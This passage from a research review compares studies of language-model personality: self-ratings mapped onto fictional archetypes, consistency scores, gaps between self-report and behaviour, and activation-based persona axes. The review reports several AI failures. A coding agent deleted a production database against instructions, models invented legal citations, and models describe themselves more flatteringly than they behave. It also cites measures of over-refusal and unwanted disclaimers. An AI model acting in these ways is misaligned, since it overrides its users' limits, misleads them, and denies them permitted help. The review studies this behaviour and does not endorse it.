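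Yoo and colleagues suggest that descriptions of AI may differ between languages in the pretraining data, but post-training data probably differ as well, and they had access to neither. Qwen also played roles less convincingly in languages with little text, which may distort the axis. Whatever the cause, a cap set in English would also have changed the model's ordinary responses in all 30 other languages, because they already fell below the English minimum.

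### Twenty-two models rate themselves

Prama and colleagues placed language models on the existing map of fictional characters using the models' ratings of themselves. They gave each model one pair of traits at a time, such as "kind" and "cruel", and had it rate its typical behaviour from 0 to 100. They then rescaled the ratings as in the original map and projected them onto its six axes.

The table shows eight of the 22 models. Higher numbers mean more Hero and more Angel, and negative numbers mean a lean towards Fool or Demon. (The paper counts Angel as negative, so the signs in that column are reversed here.)

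| Model | Hero | Angel | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.91 | 4.31 | 0.76 |
| GPT 5.0 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.11 | 4.39 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.27 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.92 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.16 | −0.41 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −1.62 | −1.64 | 0.49 |

The 22 models have a median score of 1.13 for Hero and 0.98 for Angel. The median male and median female fictional characters both score higher for Hero.

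The characters nearest to GPT 5.0 include the androids Data from *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and Vision from *WandaVision*, the artificial helper Janet from *The Good Place*, and two doctors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is close to Arthur and Ariadne from *Inception* and the palaeontologist Ellie Sattler from *Jurassic Park*. Grok 4 is near Janet and several engineers and scientists. Qwen 2.5 32B is close to Macbeth, Theon Greyjoy from *Game of Thrones* and Cypher, the traitor in *The Matrix*. HAL isn't on the map, so none of the models could have matched him.

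GPT 5.0's profile is also extreme, with a longer trait vector than any of the 2,000 fictional characters. This is weak evidence of how strong the model's personality is, because each character's scores are averaged over dozens of raters, whose disagreements pull the averages towards the middle, while the model's scores come from a single answer to each question.

### Noise, reversed scales and consistency

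Prama and colleagues measured consistency by asking whether a model's traits go together as they do in fictional characters. Raters who find a character introverted, for example, usually also find the character reserved. For each trait $j$, they predicted the model's answer from its other 463 answers:

$$\hat{x}_j = \sum_{k \neq j} w_{jk}\, x_k,$$

where the weights $w_{jk}$ come from the human ratings. The consistency score is the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 in the group that they labelled closed-source, and was below 0.5 for all the others. Llama 4 scored 0.08, and rated itself kind and respectful but also traitorous and ferocious.

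Random answering could explain the results of the weaker models whose archetype scores are near zero, but not those of every weaker model. Each axis has length 1, so an independent error of about 10 points in every answer would change the Hero score by only about 0.1. Even completely random answers would typically produce a score within 0.3 of zero. Qwen 2.5 32B's scores are much further from zero than that, and the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor is also much too large to come from random answers.

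A model could also confuse the two ends of the scale. One that would otherwise rate itself as a kind and capable helper would then appear as a Fool and a Demon. The consistency score wouldn't reveal this, because reversing every answer also reverses every prediction and leaves the correlation unchanged. Qwen 2.5 32B, whose answers describe it as genocidal and often in tears, may have confused the ends on many of the questions. Asking each question again with the two traits swapped would test this.

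A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can give "diligent" and "motivated" similar ratings based on what the words mean, even if it is neither. A model that described itself accurately would score lower if no fictional character had the same combination of traits. For some questions, such as "tall" or "short" and "Coke" or "Pepsi", it's hard to say what an accurate answer from a language model would be.

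Prama and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups to more thorough alignment training in closed models. They list DeepSeek V3 as open-source in one table and closed-source in another. Its parameters are public, so its consistency of 0.77 makes it a clear exception to the claimed divide. Differences in ability could explain the pattern at least as well. Prama and colleagues also report the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, as 1.0 for every model in one passage and 0 for the closed models in another. If only the open models ran at 1.0, the higher temperature could account for some of their inconsistency.

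### Self-ratings as an audit

An audit should identify a model's traits better than simple questioning does, but this study only questions the models. During post-training, developers teach models to be helpful and harmless and to describe themselves that way, so a high Angel score could come from good behaviour or from a well-learned self-description. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this and call the self-ratings outputs of the same process that shapes the behaviour.

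The study included no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed. The questionnaire would work poorly on base models, but researchers could instead have them continue an interview in which an unnamed speaker describes themselves.

To compare the self-ratings with behaviour, Prama and colleagues collected examples of failures. Nearly all the models in the study rate themselves as knowledgeable, but lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that ChatGPT invented. A coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unasked. These cases show that a model can describe itself flatteringly and still fail seriously. The study has no behavioural score for each model, so it can't show whether models with higher Angel scores fail less often.

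*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measures both self-report and behavior. It starts from a common objection to giving models human personality tests. The tests may ask about traits that don't describe how models differ, so poor results could be due to the test. Earlier studies had also found that models tend to agree with statements regardless of content, and that their answers change with the order of the options. Answers to questions that measure one trait in people also don't reliably correlate in models.

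Contreras therefore wrote 300 new questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers were very stable and formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five traits.

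Across the models, the average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait with the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The correlation for any one trait is imprecise because there are 25 models and the human ratings are imperfect. But the human ratings agreed reasonably well with separate ratings by language models (0.51), so the people were not guessing. The poor match also can't be due to borrowing questions from human psychology. It is a bad sign for the 464 traits, which come from a quiz for people about fictional characters.

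Self-ratings are still somewhat informative. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models described how they usually handle everyday tasks, and their descriptions matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour in concrete situations. Self-ratings may work better for detecting a change within one model. For example, GPT-4o rated its own code as insecure after fine-tuning on insecure code.

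Another way to study a model's personality is to have it choose how to behave. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) told nine models to adopt one of two traits for a conversation without revealing which, and had another model guess the choice from the reply. They then ranked 144 traits by how often each was guessed over more than 10,000 rounds per model. All nine models favoured traits such as systematic, methodical and analytical, and differed most on traits such as poetic and playful.

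This method avoids asking models to describe themselves, but a preference shown under instruction may still differ from what a model does when nobody mentions traits. The favoured traits resemble those at the Assistant's end of the trait analysis by Lu and colleagues, which also includes "methodical". This is modest evidence that the two methods measure something in common.

### Comparing the two maps

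| | Map from activations | Map of fictional characters |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the list | Researchers, with Claude Sonnet 4 | The makers of an online personality quiz |
| What is on the map | 275 roles, mostly general types | 2,000 named characters |
| What the numbers measure | Activations during role-play | Fans' ratings, or a model's ratings of itself |
| Zero point | The average role | The middle of the rating scales |
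| Size | 4 to 19 components for 70% of the variance | 6 axes for about 75% |
| Main axis | Fantastical to Assistant-like | Fool to Hero |

A few dimensions are enough for both maps, but they may not be the same dimensions. The percentages also depend on which roles or traits are on the list.

The Assistant Axis probably overlaps with two axes of the fictional map, Fool–Hero and Traditionalist–Adventurer. The fool is among the roles farthest from the Assistant in Gemma and Llama, and the contrast between "methodical" and "mercurial" resembles Traditionalist–Adventurer. An overlap with Angel–Demon is less evident, because the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant. Yet most of the closed models rate themselves more strongly as Angels than as Traditionalists. Self-ratings and activations may therefore give different results for what is most distinctive of an assistant,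 but this is based only on comparing lists of words, and nobody appears to have calculated how the axes correspond.

Both studies include Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but their results look very different. The models' consistency scores of −0.03 and 0.04 would suggest that they have no coherent character. Yet Lu and colleagues found a clear Assistant in the models' activations, at the end of an axis that the models share. Inconsistent answers therefore don't show that a model lacks a stable persona, since it may just be bad at this questionnaire.

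A joint study could start with these two models. Researchers would have them play several hundred characters from the fictional map, record the activations, and fit a formula that predicts the fans' six scores from those activations. They would then test the formula on characters from stories not used to fit it, with the names removed from the text. If the formula failed, the two maps would have little in common, or the models would be playing the characters badly. Human ratings of the performances would show which was the case.

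If the formula worked, the researchers could apply it to the model's ordinary responses as the Assistant and place the model on the fictional map without asking it to rate itself. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) already scores personality traits from activations and reports more stable results than questionnaires give. But the self-ratings that Contreras collected were also very stable, so stability isn't enough. The researchers would also need people to rate the same responses on the same traits, without knowing which model wrote them, and then check whether the activation scores or the self-ratings came closer to these ratings.

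The researchers should also steer the models towards Hero or Demon and check whether behaviour and self-ratings change together. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examines this question for risk-taking. If they used Olmo 3 as a third model, they could repeat the measurements on its saved versions from pretraining onwards and compare each version's position with the characters in the text it had learned from by then.
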